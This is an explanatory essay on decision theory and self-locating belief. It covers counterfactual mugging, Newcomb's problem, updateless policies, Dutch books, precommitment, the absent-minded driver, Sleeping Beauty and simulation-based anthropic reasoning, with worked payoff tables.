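According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an overview article with the same title as Nesov's post, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes any benefit nor gives the agent evidence of one.

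One reader of Nesov's post tried to build a realistic version. A lottery has sold all but two of its $100 tickets without a winner, so one of the remaining two must win $10,000. You are out when the sellers call, and your neighbour Bob buys one of the tickets for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Most people would probably pay him, but other readers pointed out that you also have a friendship with Bob to protect. It also isn't clear that he would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him. If he would have given them to you anyway, your winnings don't depend on your policy, and the case is about fairness or gratitude.

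The best policy also depends on which predictors the agent might meet. Another reader proposed "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, with prior credence q that it will be No-mega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is the better policy only if q is below about 33%. An updateless agent therefore doesn't pay everyone who makes this kind of claim.

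### Newcomb's problem

Both cases are based on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Meacham (2010) explains in *Binding and Its Consequences* that both sides expect the evidential theorist to end up richer but disagree about whether this shows that taking one box is rational. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

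The agent in Newcomb's problem learns nothing relevant before it chooses. Its policy is just the act of taking one box or two, so an updateless agent has no observation to disregard. But if the closed box is made of glass, an agent that sees $1,000,000 inside and conditions on this will take both boxes under either theory, since taking one is no longer evidence of anything it doesn't already know. Arbital notes that the hitchhiker problem has a similar structure to this transparent version. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the million, and paying the fare corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind.

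An evidential theorist who takes one box in the original problem may therefore still refuse to pay the driver. A causal theorist who can choose a policy before the driver looks at her face will choose to pay, because her policy can still influence his forecast.

### Who bears the cost of the plan

In the hitchhiker case with a perfect driver, the traveller who pays is never worse off than if her policy were to refuse. She loses $1,000 but lives, whereas a refuser dies. In the mugging, an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 worse off than one that refuses, and only the possible reward on heads offsets that loss. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, another forum post, calls the first kind of case "all-upside" and the second "mixed-upside".

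The prior matters much more in mixed-upside cases. An updateless agent pays Omega because it started with a credence of 0.5 in heads. If that credence had been below about 1%, its best policy would have been to refuse. By contrast, if the driver predicts perfectly, the traveller should plan to pay whatever her other credences are.

The driver's accuracy affects this classification. If he sometimes makes mistakes, then on some nights he would abandon a traveller who would have paid and rescue one who wouldn't. At 99% accuracy, a policy of paying is still a very good gamble, but a traveller who adopts it has a 1% chance of dying in a situation where a refuser would have survived.

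A commenter on the same post argues that the gains in all-upside cases, as in the other kind, go to possible versions of the agent other than the one that makes the sacrifice. The difference is that the choice in an all-upside case can determine whether the agent is in that situation. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who would refuse to pay in town never gets there. An agent that meets Omega on tails is in that position whatever its policy is, so refusing leaves it $100 better off.

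### A mugging without a mugger

A predictor can reward a plan without having unusual preferences. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. Bob's losses follow the Brier score, so he does best by reporting his true probability. They play once, and Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is very good at working out how she thinks.

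Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob's probability that it is high falls to zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. If she never shows her card, Bob has no evidence about it and says 0.5, which costs her 25 cents.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
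|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help. If she shows half of them, Bob will put the probability that a hidden card is high at 2/3, and her expected loss will be about 33 cents. She would do best by showing a low card when Bob expected her to hide it, but he understands her too well for that to work. The traveller in the desert has the same difficulty, since she would do best by convincing the driver that she will pay and then not paying.

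Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. A low card corresponds to tails, because Alice can then avoid a loss that would help her only if she had drawn the other card. According to LessWrong, Garrabrant prefers this version because the original can feel like a trick, while here the player creates the situation herself by trying to keep a secret. Bob considers what Alice would have done with the other card only because it helps him state an accurate probability, not to test her or reward anything.

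Alice does better with a policy of never showing her card, even when the mix of high and low cards is uneven. If a fraction h of the cards are high and both players know it, her expected loss is h if she shows low cards and h² if she never does, and h² is smaller than h for every fraction between 0 and 1. But an updating Alice with a low card will show it, because she already knows she doesn't have a high card, which is the case where hiding helps.

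### Is the refuser's loss a Dutch book?

By its own prior, an agent that refuses Omega forgoes an average of $4,950. This isn't a loss in every state, and on tails the refuser ends up $100 ahead of an agent that pays. A side bet can remove this advantage. Suppose that, before the toss, anyone can bet on the coin at even odds, and that the paying agent bets $5,050 on tails. Its results, in dollars, are then:

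| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with Omega | +10,000 | −100 |
| Side bet on tails | −5,050 | +5,050 |
| Total | +4,950 | +4,950 |

A refuser that doesn't bet ends with nothing on either outcome, so it is $4,950 behind on both. An even bet wouldn't help the refuser catch up, because it only moves money from one outcome to the other. The refuser's results on heads and tails always add up to zero, while the payer's add up to $9,900, so whatever bet the refuser makes, the payer can choose one that puts the payer exactly $4,950 ahead on both outcomes.

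This should trouble someone who refuses to pay because an average is a poor guide to a single toss, since the comparison no longer involves an average. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the agent should stop caring about heads once it has seen tails. The timing is also a problem, because Nesov's agent doesn't hear of the game until the coin has landed. If it had known early enough to arrange the bet, it could also have bound itself to pay.

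A symmetric version of the mugging does without the side bet. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent now has four policies, with these results in dollars:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +9,900 | +9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | +10,000 |
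| Pay only on tails | +10,000 | −100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

According to LessWrong, Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it independently came up with this version, known as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. As in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, refusing saves the agent $100 whatever it would have done on the other outcome. An updating agent that reasons this way refuses on either outcome and ends with nothing, although it could have had $9,900 for certain.

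An updating agent that follows evidential decision theory may reason differently, because it may see its payment on heads as evidence that it would also have paid on tails. If paying raises its credence that it would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point, its expected gain is more than the $100 it pays. The symmetric case is therefore most clearly a problem for updating agents that follow causal decision theory, or that see no connection between their choices on heads and tails.

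An agent that refuses in the symmetric case forgoes a sure gain, but this isn't a Dutch book, because the agent accepts no losing bet and ends with what it had at the start. Unlike the agent that underreacted to forecasts, it loses no money to a bookmaker. Its valuations after tails agree with its earlier conditional credences, so a bookmaker has no later sale price to exploit.

Omega also bases a payment on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, which Lewis's bookmaker couldn't do. His tickets pay according to the weather, about which he knows no more than the agent does. If bookmakers could use forecasts of an agent's choices in this way, they could take money from some agents that condition perfectly.

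Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a diachronic Dutch book of this kind in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. As Schwarz describes it in *More troublesome sequential choices*, the agent can pay 20 cents at the first stage to avoid the second. At the second stage, it may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. A predictor has put $3 in each box that she expected the agent not to buy. She can have expected it to buy at most one, so at least one box contains $3. The agent must therefore consider at least one of the boxes 50% or more likely to contain $3, which gives that box an expected value of at least $1.50. According to causal decision theory, the agent should buy a box.

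But the box that the agent buys is probably empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the box has an expected value of 30 cents and costs $1. At the first stage, the agent can foresee that it will buy a box and expects to lose 70 cents by doing so, so it pays the 20 cents to stop itself. It then loses 20 cents for certain, though it could have declined at both stages and lost nothing.

This agent accepts a transaction that leaves it with a sure loss, whereas the agent that refuses to pay in the mugging never does. The loss also depends on the agent following causal theory, since an evidential agent at the second stage would treat its purchase as evidence that the box is empty and keep its dollar. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which makes a related argument against causal theory, concludes that agents following either theory can be dynamically inconsistent, but only causal agents are vulnerable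 to the kind of Dutch book it describes. Doing badly ex ante and being open to exploitation are therefore different faults. *Open-minded updatelessness* defines a separate requirement for avoiding each and shows that an agent that keeps thinking of new possibilities can't always satisfy both.

### When binding oneself is for sale

An updating agent could also do well in these cases if it were able to bind itself in advance. *Counterfactual Mugging* suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request. On tails, the agent then chooses between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it pays the $100. The traveller could sign a similar contract, with a penalty larger than the fare.

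Suppose someone offers such a contract for $3,000 before Omega makes its forecast. A naive agent sees that paying is the better plan and assumes it will follow through, so it sees no reason to buy the contract. If the coin lands tails, it refuses to pay. Because Omega predicts what the agent will do rather than what it intends, the agent gets nothing on heads either. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse. It values the game at $0 without the contract and $4,950 with it, so it buys the contract and expects to net $1,950. A resolute agent expects the full $4,950 because it can keep to the plan without a contract.

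In the symmetric mugging, a contract covering both outcomes would leave the sophisticated agent with $6,900 whichever way the coin landed, while a resolute agent would have $9,900. The sophisticated agent again forgoes a sure gain, and the $3,000 difference goes to the seller. Like the causal agent that pays 20 cents to avoid the boxes, it pays to stop itself from making a choice. The contract is still worth buying for an agent that knows it would otherwise refuse.

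The naive agent may do better in the desert, depending on what the driver can detect. Parfit's traveller gives herself away when she lies, but a naive traveller isn't lying when she promises to pay, because she believes she will. A driver who can only recognize lies will take her home, where she will change her mind and keep the money. Parfit rules this out by assuming that the traveller wouldn't believe she was going to keep her promise unless it were true. A driver who predicts her actions, instead of only detecting lies, would leave her behind.

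The timing of the contract also matters. Suppose the agent can sign only after Omega has made its forecast but before the toss. A causal agent would turn the contract down even if it were free, because signing can't affect the forecast and would only commit the agent to losing $100 if the coin lands tails, an expected loss of $50. An evidential agent may still sign, because its signature is evidence that Omega expected it to pay. LessWrong reports general agreement that an agent that can commit itself in advance should do so, but for causal agents this holds only if the commitment comes early enough to influence the forecast.

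Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent might have an extra option that settles its later actions, as the contract does, or it might have the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, the agent would have acted that way anyway, and if the plan conflicts with the theory at some step, the agent can't carry it out without violating the theory. A resolute agent therefore needs a different decision rule as well as the willpower to follow it.

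Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, whose case of Eve and the apple raises the same issue, conclude that such results don't count against standard decision theory. They think Eve gets into trouble because she can't bind herself. Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. He shows that accepting the principle would affect other disputes, including the argument that evidential theorists are right about Newcomb's problem because they end up richer. He thinks we should reject it because it resembles an earlier principle about mixed acts, in which an agent leaves its choice to a chance device, and has similar problems.

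The principle would excuse an updating agent that meets Omega without warning and refuses to pay. Eve knows in advance that she will be offered the slices, so she would know what to commit to if she had a way to bind herself. Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the toss, when it is too late to sign a contract about it. It would have had to sign a much more general contract earlier, committing itself to honour any deal it would have accepted if told about it in time.

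## Models of agents that forget

An agent that forgets and reconsiders at each step can depart from its own best plan even when nobody is predicting it. Conditioning agents are safe from Dutch books only if they lose no information. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) examines what happens without that assumption. An agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had or can't tell apart several points at which it must choose. Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent absentminded if it can pass through two such points in succession without noticing.

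### The absent-minded driver

Their main example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. His home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he will spend the night in a motel at the end of the road, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this before he leaves the bar.

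If he has to pick one action for every junction, he should drive on and settle for the motel, because a plan to exit always takes him off at the first exit. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance, with a fresh draw at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

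Tossing a fair coin at each junction has an expected payoff of 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. A single toss in the bar wouldn't help, since it could only choose between always exiting and always driving on. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing in 1957 that agents gain from this kind of repeated randomizing only if they are absentminded.

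### Second thoughts at a junction

The driver sets out with this plan and comes to a junction. He was certain that he would reach one, and his preferences haven't changed. But he now needs a self-locating belief, a credence about which junction he is at. Over many trips on this plan, he reaches the second junction twice for every three times he reaches the first, so his credence that he is at the first should be 3/5.

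Suppose he now reconsiders p, both for this junction and for any later one. If he is at the first junction, a given p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, he gets home with probability 1 − p and otherwise reaches the motel, which is worth 4 − 3p. By his present credences, the value of p is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

His original plan scores 1.6 on this formula, but continuing with probability 1/3 scores 1.8, the highest possible. He therefore wants to exit twice as often as he had planned. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every junction would average only 1 per trip, no better than going straight to the motel.

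Changing the plan also changes the credence on which he based the change. If he had been continuing with probability 1/3, his credence that he is at the first junction would be 3/4, and the same calculation would then give 1/2 as the best probability of continuing. The adjustments stop only at 4/9, where the plan is optimal given the credence it produces. From the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the only plan he would not revise at a junction isn't the best one.

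### What the driver can control

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one junction decides what to do there, and he can't also decide what to do at the other, where he isn't. He should therefore hold the other choice fixed at the planned 2/3 and compare his two actions here. Piccione and Rubinstein give the calculation themselves:

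Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The 2 in the second line is the value of reaching the second junction and following the plan, since he then gets home a third of the time and otherwise reaches the motel. Exiting and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. They are equally good only if he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. If he expected to continue more often there, he would prefer to exit at this one, and if he expected to continue less often, he would prefer to continue at this one.

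The two calculations use the same credences but make different assumptions about which junctions the driver's decision affects. He gets 1/3 only if he assumes that a new decision will also apply at the second junction but not at the first if he has already passed it, because his 2/5 credence that he has passed it depends on his having used the old plan there. He gets 1.6 for both actions only if he assumes that his decision affects this junction alone. He could also assume that he reasons the same way, and so makes the same decision, at both junctions. He is then choosing p for the whole trip, as he did in the bar, and the answer is again 2/3.

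Aumann, Hart and Perry say that controlling a later choice would take wizardry. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event that tells him nothing about what he will do when the same circumstances recur. They also describe a way to control the later choice. A computer program makes the driver's decision at each junction, and he can either approve its output or replace it with a program that will run automatically from then on. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and he believes that he approved it at any earlier junction. He then expects a payoff of 1.8 from replacing it with one that continues with probability 1/3, compared with 1.6 from keeping it. But that belief can't be true of a driver who replaces the program whenever he can, because he would always do so at the first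 junction. His average payoff would then fall from 4/3 to 1.

Holding the other choices fixed can leave an agent stuck with a bad plan. Suppose an agent sets a switch, forgets how it set it, and then sets another. It receives 2 if both switches are up, 1 if both are down, and 0 if they differ. If it plans to set both down, changing either choice alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with this structure and prove that the best plan always passes the test of changing one action at a time, though worse plans may pass too. An agent that practises policy selection would compare whole plans and set both switches up.

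The earlier proof about updating allowed only one observation, and so one act, in each state. The driver can make the same observation twice on one trip, so one rule governs two acts, which is why p² appears in the value of the plan. The forum post *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* compares this with Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice is correlated with the predictor's forecast. The driver's two decisions are also correlated, but his poor memory is enough to correlate them.

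### What a memory is worth

A driver who could remember whether he had already passed a junction would get home every time and receive 4 instead of 4/3, so recall is worth 8/3 to him. It would be worth more on a longer road. Suppose that his home is off the last of several identical junctions and that every earlier exit is worth 0. With three junctions, the best he can do without recall is continue with probability 8/9, which is worth about 1.05. With four or more, he can't improve on driving straight to the motel for a payoff of 1, so recall is worth 3.

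Part of this loss comes from having to follow the same rule at both junctions. Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to face the first junction. If one always exits and the other always continues, they get home whenever the one who continues comes first, for an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver can't achieve this because he can't assign himself different roles.

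An agent that forgets a fact may still remember what to do about it. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see a battlefield but can't describe it to the artillery, though he can tell them whether to fire. Similarly, someone might read a long report, forget its contents and remember only the decision it led to. How well an agent can do therefore depends both on what it will forget and on whether it can leave itself instructions.

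Forgetting also makes the best plan harder to find. An agent with perfect recall can start from its last decision and work backwards, solving each one separately. An absentminded agent has to choose all its probabilities together, and because these are multiplied together, the value of the plan may have several local maxima.

### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's credence of 3/5 is open to dispute. The standard case for discussing such credences is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. It has the same structure as another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and arrange to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows the arrangement, but when she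 wakes she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be?

"Thirders" such as Elga say 1/3. As Briggs sets out the argument, the researchers could toss the coin after the Monday waking, so if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. She must then give the three possible wakings equal credence. "Halfers" such as David Lewis say 1/2, because she had that credence on Sunday and has since learned nothing she didn't expect.

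The driver's credence of 3/5 is a thirder's answer, because it comes from counting visits to junctions. A halfer would keep the probability each complete trip had in the bar and divide it equally among the junctions on that trip, which gives the first junction a credence of 2/3. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that the paradox depends on the thirder's answer and disappears for halfers.

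Nine typical trips under the best plan show why. The driver exits at the first junction on three of them, gets home on two, and reaches the motel on four, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 per trip. A halfer at a junction weights each trip equally and still values the plan at 4/3. A thirder weights each visit equally, so the six trips that reach the second junction count twice, and the average over the fifteen visits is 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Grove and Halpern with noticing the odd result that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while in the bar but would refuse it at the first junction he reached.

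The halfer avoids that oddity but can't use Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply. With a credence of 2/3 in being at the first junction and the choice at the other junction held fixed, continuing has an expected payoff of 5/3 and exiting has one of 4/3, so a halfer who used the reply would abandon the plan and always continue. The halfer instead keeps to the plan by treating the choice as settling what happens at both junctions, while the thirder treats it as affecting only one.

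### Betting at every waking

Forgetful agents may meet the same bet more than once, which can change whether it is worth taking. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a traveller who can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if he ends up at a certain destination. He is always offered a ticket when his chance of getting there is 1/4, and this ticket loses $5 on average. Half the time he is also offered a second ticket, at a later stage when his chance has risen to 1/2. He can't tell the offers apart. If he buys whenever he is asked, he gains $5 on average, because the second ticket gains $20 on average when it is offered, which more than makes up for the loss on the first.

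Christopher Hitchcock used repeated bets to construct a Dutch book against halfers, which Briggs examines. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty an even bet of $15 on tails. At each waking, he offers her an even bet of $10 on heads. To make sure he knows no more than she does, he sleeps and wakes on the same schedule and takes the same drug. If Beauty accepts every bet, her results in dollars are:

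| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday bet | no waking | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Whether she accepts the waking bets depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. A causal decision theorist considers only the bet in front of her, since accepting it has no effect on what she does at the other waking. If she is a halfer, she considers the bet fair and will take it for a small bonus. An evidential decision theorist treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts at the other waking, if there is one. She expects to win $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails, so she refuses even if she is a halfer.

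Briggs then constructs a book against thirders who follow evidential theory. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads. At each waking, she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. If she accepts everything, she again loses $5 either way. These are the expected values, in dollars, of accepting each waking bet:

| | Hitchcock's bet | Briggs's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 0 | −7.50 |
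| Evidential halfer | −5 | −5 |
| Causal thirder | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Evidential thirder | −10 | 0 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse both bets. Briggs proves that neither is open to a Dutch book, assuming that Beauty bets the same way at any two wakings she can't tell apart. Vincent Conitzer replied in 2015 with a Dutch book for a variant of the experiment, and argued that it works against evidential theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. It relies on Beauty's choice also being evidence of what she does at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical, a connection that Briggs's proof doesn't include. An evidential theorist could deny that connection, but would then have to explain why a choice is evidence only of what one does in exact duplicates of the present situation.

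The bookmaker in these cases must follow the announced schedule. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders in general, but Briggs, following Hitchcock, shows that it works only by deception. If the bookmaker offers his second bet only on Monday, a Beauty who knows this can infer from his arrival that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2, and she declines the bet. If he also comes on Tuesday, she makes money when the coin lands tails.

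The Dutch books can't settle whether 1/2 or 1/3 is the right credence, because a causal thirder and an evidential halfer accept and refuse the same bets. Beauty could also choose her policy on Sunday. Accepting Hitchcock's bet at every waking would win $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails, an average loss of $5. Briggs's bet has the same average loss, with the heads and tails outcomes swapped. An updateless Beauty would therefore refuse both bets, and she wouldn't need a credence about what day it was.

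### When the evidence gets worse

Beauty cannot control what the drug does to her memory, but in other cases the rule an agent follows determines whether it keeps its beliefs. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that an agent whose evidence deteriorates should keep the beliefs that its earlier evidence supported. This contradicts the common view that beliefs should always match current evidence.

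Suppose you build a machine that will make an exact copy of your body and your kitchen, with you sitting at the table. On Monday you are confident that you once went to school. By Saturday the copy exists and has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your evidence consists of these, it no longer favours your being the original, and your confidence that you went to school would fall to 1/2 if it matched that evidence. But you knew on Monday exactly what would happen, and you didn't regard it as a reason to doubt that you had been to school. A predictor that simulates people would raise similar questions.

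Schwarz offers a Dutch book against anyone who gives up the belief that they once went to school. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday you think the ticket is worth 50 cents, so you sell it back for 60 cents and lose 30. You could also manipulate your own beliefs. If you feared that a lump in your neck was cancerous, you could have someone make a hundred copies of you with benign lumps. You would then be almost certain that your lump was benign, although it hadn't changed.

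Schwarz notes that the bookmaker may not make a profit. If he can't tell you from your copy, he has to offer both of you Saturday's deal, which amounts to a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if its holder never went to school. The copy gains 60 cents, and the bookmaker loses 30 cents overall. Schwarz thinks this doesn't matter, because you still took a loss you could have foreseen and avoided. One could reply that your choices are at fault, not your beliefs, since a resolute chooser would refuse Saturday's offer and lose nothing. But Schwarz's argument from accuracy doesn't depend on how you choose, since you could foresee on Monday that doubting your past would make your beliefs less accurate.

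A defender of the common view might say that you have real memories and the copy doesn't, so your evidence still favours being the original. Schwarz answers with a case about three chests, one of which holds treasure. You see inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday, but never inside the blue one. If you find the treasure, someone resets your mind that night to the state it would have been in if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. If only real memories count as evidence, your credence that the treasure is in the blue chest should rise from 1/3 to nearly 1 if it is there, and to 1/2 if it isn't. On Sunday, a bookmaker can sell you a ticket that pays a dollar if the treasure isn't in the blue chest for about 67 cents, then buy it back on Wednesday for 50 cents or less.

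Schwarz advises keeping a credence of 1/3 for each chest, because you know that your state on Wednesday won't depend on what you saw, so your apparent memories are uninformative. The advice also seems to fit other agents whose records someone can alter in a known way, such as an AI system whose context is edited between decisions.

Some philosophers reject any requirement that links present beliefs to past ones. On their view, which Sarah Moss calls time-slice epistemology, whether you are rational now depends only on your present state of mind, and forgetting is never irrational. Schwarz replies that if you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and then take one out, you ought to believe that one is left. He argues that we can explain this only by assuming that you should still have the information about the two apples when you see one removed. He accepts that people can't remember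 everything and may do well to discard what they are unlikely to need. An ideally rational agent would forget nothing, but what a limited agent should keep depends partly on empirical facts about its limitations.

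## Models in which the agent may be a simulation

If a predictor forecasts an agent's choice by simulating the agent, the simulation faces the same decision and can't tell that it is a simulation. Some writers think this lets an updating agent follow the best ex ante policy without becoming updateless. The agent conditions on everything it observes and acts on its present beliefs, but those beliefs give some probability to its being the simulation.

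In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent gives credence 0.5 to each position. If it is the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 there, and the real agent gets that money however many boxes it takes. If it is the real agent, taking only the closed box costs it the $1,000 in the open one. The expected advantage of taking one box is therefore

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

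A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation, because the agent is unsure which of two effects its choice will have and isn't treating the choice as evidence about what is in the box. Taking one box is still better at much lower credences, as long as the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above about 0.1%.

### Does predicting someone mean copying them?

According to *Outside the Box*, a popular article from the physics institute FQxI, the computer scientists Radford Neal and Scott Aaronson came up with this reply independently. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor has to create a copy of the person choosing between the boxes. That person could base the decision on anything, such as whether the words in a childhood memory have an odd number of letters. A predictor must then be able to predict the memory too,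 and Aaronson counts anything that can do this as another instance of the person.

One reader objected to Aaronson's solution, arguing that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. The reader added that if the solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether people knew and accepted it. Aaronson's argument therefore seems stronger for someone who might decide on a whim than for someone with a settled view about Newcomb's problem.

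In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor simulates nothing. "CDT" is causal decision theory, and "anthropics" here means reasoning about which observer one is. Perhaps what an agent identifies with should depend only on behaviour, and an accurate prediction matches the agent's behaviour.

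### How much credence to give it

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it fills the closed box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent faces one decision on heads and two on tails, as Sleeping Beauty does. A halfer assigns a credence of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

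With $1,000 in the open box, both of them take one box. But suppose the open box contains $400,000. The advantage of taking one box, in dollars, is then:

| Open box contains | Judged ex ante | Causal halfer | Causal thirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +499,000 | +249,250 | +332,667 |
| $400,000 | +100,000 | −50,000 | +66,667 |

The halfer takes both boxes in the second case, although taking one is the better policy. The thirder's figure is always two-thirds of the ex ante advantage, because the agent faces 1.5 decisions on average and the thirder in effect divides that advantage among them. The thirder therefore always favours the choice that is better ex ante.

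This gives an agent a reason to want a thirder's credences, but it isn't evidence that they are correct. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) reaches the thirder's answer for Sleeping Beauty by conditioning on the fact that someone with exactly her present memories exists. This is more likely if she wakes twice, provided her experiences on the two days can differ in small ways. A perfect simulation has the same memories as the original, so this argument wouldn't support the thirder's answer for the 75% predictor.

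### Dependants

Cooper and colleagues define a general class of problems to see how far the approach extends. The agent chooses a policy, which here is a probability for each action. The environment contains "dependants", whose action probabilities are a function of the agent's policy. Predictors are dependants, as are twins who reason as the agent does. The agent itself is represented by a dependant that follows the policy exactly.

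The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility ex ante, given that the agent has that policy. This is an evidential standard. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem worked from the agent's DNA, a causal theorist who compared policies at any time after the agent's birth would still favour taking both boxes.

A policy is permitted for a causal agent if no other action looks better at the present decision when the agent expects to follow the policy at every other decision. Aumann, Hart and Perry applied this test to the absent-minded driver. The best plan always passes when every decision belongs to an exact copy of the agent, and Cooper and colleagues want the same result for dependants that are only similar to the agent.

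Cooper and colleagues' main example is about twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Dorothea gets 2 units of utility if she defects by testifying against her sister, plus 3 if Theodora cooperates by staying silent. Theodora has to decide twice, and a drug makes her forget the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea thinks her sister's choices depend on her own policy, and Cooper and colleagues offer three ways to model this dependence with simulations.

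The simplest approach is to find a fixed number of simulations that exactly reproduces how Theodora's behavior depends on Dorothea's. Suppose Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion is what it would be if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over the two occasions there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation should be 6/7.

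These models can't represent some kinds of dependence on an agent's policy. For example, Theodora might be certain to cooperate if Dorothea's policy were to toss a fair coin, and certain to defect if Dorothea's policy were deterministic. However many times Theodora simulated a coin-tossing Dorothea, all the simulations might happen to defect, and she couldn't then distinguish them from simulations of someone who always defects.

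Cooper and colleagues' second method uses ever larger samples, so the models approach the true dependence. It works if the dependence is continuous, meaning a very small change in the agent's policy never produces a jump in a dependant's behaviour. Their third method models only how dependants would respond to small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. This requires the dependence to be differentiable, so that the response has a definite rate.

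"Generalised generalised thirding" does not rely on simulations. Ordinary generalised thirding gives each position a credence proportional to how often the agent expects it to occur. The new rule multiplies this by a weight for each dependant, which must be large enough to account for how strongly that dependant responds to the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence is differentiable, the permitted policies are exactly those where ex ante expected utility has a zero or negative rate of change as the policy starts to shift towards any action. The best policy meets this condition, so a causal agent with these credences can always follow that policy.

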